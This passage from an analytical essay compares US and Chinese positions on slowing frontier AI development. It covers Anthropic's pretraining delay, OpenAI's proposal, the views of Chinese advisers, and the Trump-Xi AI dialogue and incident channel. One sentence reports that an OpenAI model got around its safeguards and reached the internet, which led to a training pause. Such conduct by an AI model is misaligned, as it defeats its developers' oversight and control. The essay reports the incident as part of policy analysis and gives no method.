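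He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He supported restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures to stop people from copying a model by training another on its answers. The essay therefore belongs in a mixed group, since it describes both a danger to everyone from runaway AI and a danger from rival authoritarian governments.

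It is difficult to slow AI development and also keep a lead over China. Amodei wrote that slowing down enough to gain "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. He later estimated that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If democratic countries slowed down by a year or more, they would use up that lead unless chip restrictions lengthened it or China slowed down too. If Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models, as Dodge and Hochberg believe, an American slowdown would also hold them back, but nobody can say by how much.

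Chip restrictions might lengthen the lead, but they also make Chinese cooperation less likely. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to "curb" Chinese AI through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies. NATO's 1979 decision also combined pressure with an offer to negotiate, and agreement came only after several years and a change of Soviet leader.

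Unlike NATO, Anthropic began with some restraint. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, and said that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research to improve later ones, though safety research would be exempt. This wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wanted Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

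Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might take AI to a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Even those figures overstate the delay, because a company could keep using its older models for research during each wait. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei described a narrower purpose for the wait, which was to stop a new model from immediately improving the next one and give researchers time to study it.

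Six weeks is roughly a tenth to a quarter of the lead Amodei claims over China, so the delay gave up some of that lead. The pause was partial because smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public eleven days earlier, and a reputation for caution may help it with investors and regulators.

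Freedom Bunker quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who objected that costly rules would protect established companies from newcomers. Anthropic's proposals of June 2026 partly address this objection because they would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. Small companies would be exempt, but one trying to overtake Anthropic would soon be covered.

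OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggested limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence and said these limits could change as safety methods improve. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that they also wanted common standards so that careful companies would not lose ground to faster ones. OpenAI had paused training most of its capable models in September after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet.

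Amodei's position makes more sense as a way to gain a few months than to gain the years he wants. Whether it leads to restraint or to a longer race depends on China's response, which neither his company nor his government controls.

### What Chinese officials and advisers say

In July 2025, Chinese premier Li Qiang published a global plan for governing AI and proposed an international organisation to carry it out. A year later in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create new injustices. In both statements China presented exclusion as one of the dangers, as one might expect from a government that cannot buy the best chips. Dodge and Hochberg think China wants the organisation so that it can write the rules itself.

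Chinese leaders also talk about a danger to everyone. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

Prominent Chinese specialists did not accept a slower pace when they discussed the essays of 30 November at a forum in Hong Kong a few days later. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report, gives their views. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, put development first and wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a research institute on AI strategy, recommended safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those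 in civil aviation. Xue Lan, of Tsinghua University, said that recursive self-improvement had already begun. All three were advisers or academics, so they did not speak for the government.

Their position is closer to Amodei's than the argument over speed suggests, since he also wants safety standards, incident reports and limits on self-improving systems. It also resembles Kosygin's first response to proposed limits on missile defences. His government accepted limits five years later, after Soviet analysts had come to share some American doubts about the defences. Xue's remark is a weak sign that some Chinese analysts see the same problem as the American companies, but it does not show that Chinese leaders would accept a limit while they are behind.

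### What the two governments have done

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that their summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for a channel to report serious incidents. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

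Trump ruled out a slowdown almost immediately, saying on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Three days later, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors but does not limit any company's models.

The American government had nonetheless restricted some companies that summer. Anthropic suspended two of its most capable models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another, according to Fortune. Those steps limited who could use the models but did not slow development of new ones.

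On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that a week later nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Like the hotline of 1963, the plan addresses misunderstandings without setting any limits.

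Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue that month. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no military limits. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

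The Shenzhen understanding could become a real restraint if the governments defined it. They have not said whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, and TechRadar found no explanation of how anyone would check. Meanwhile, both continue to compete over chips. On the day the presidents met, a new American rule further restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. The two leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
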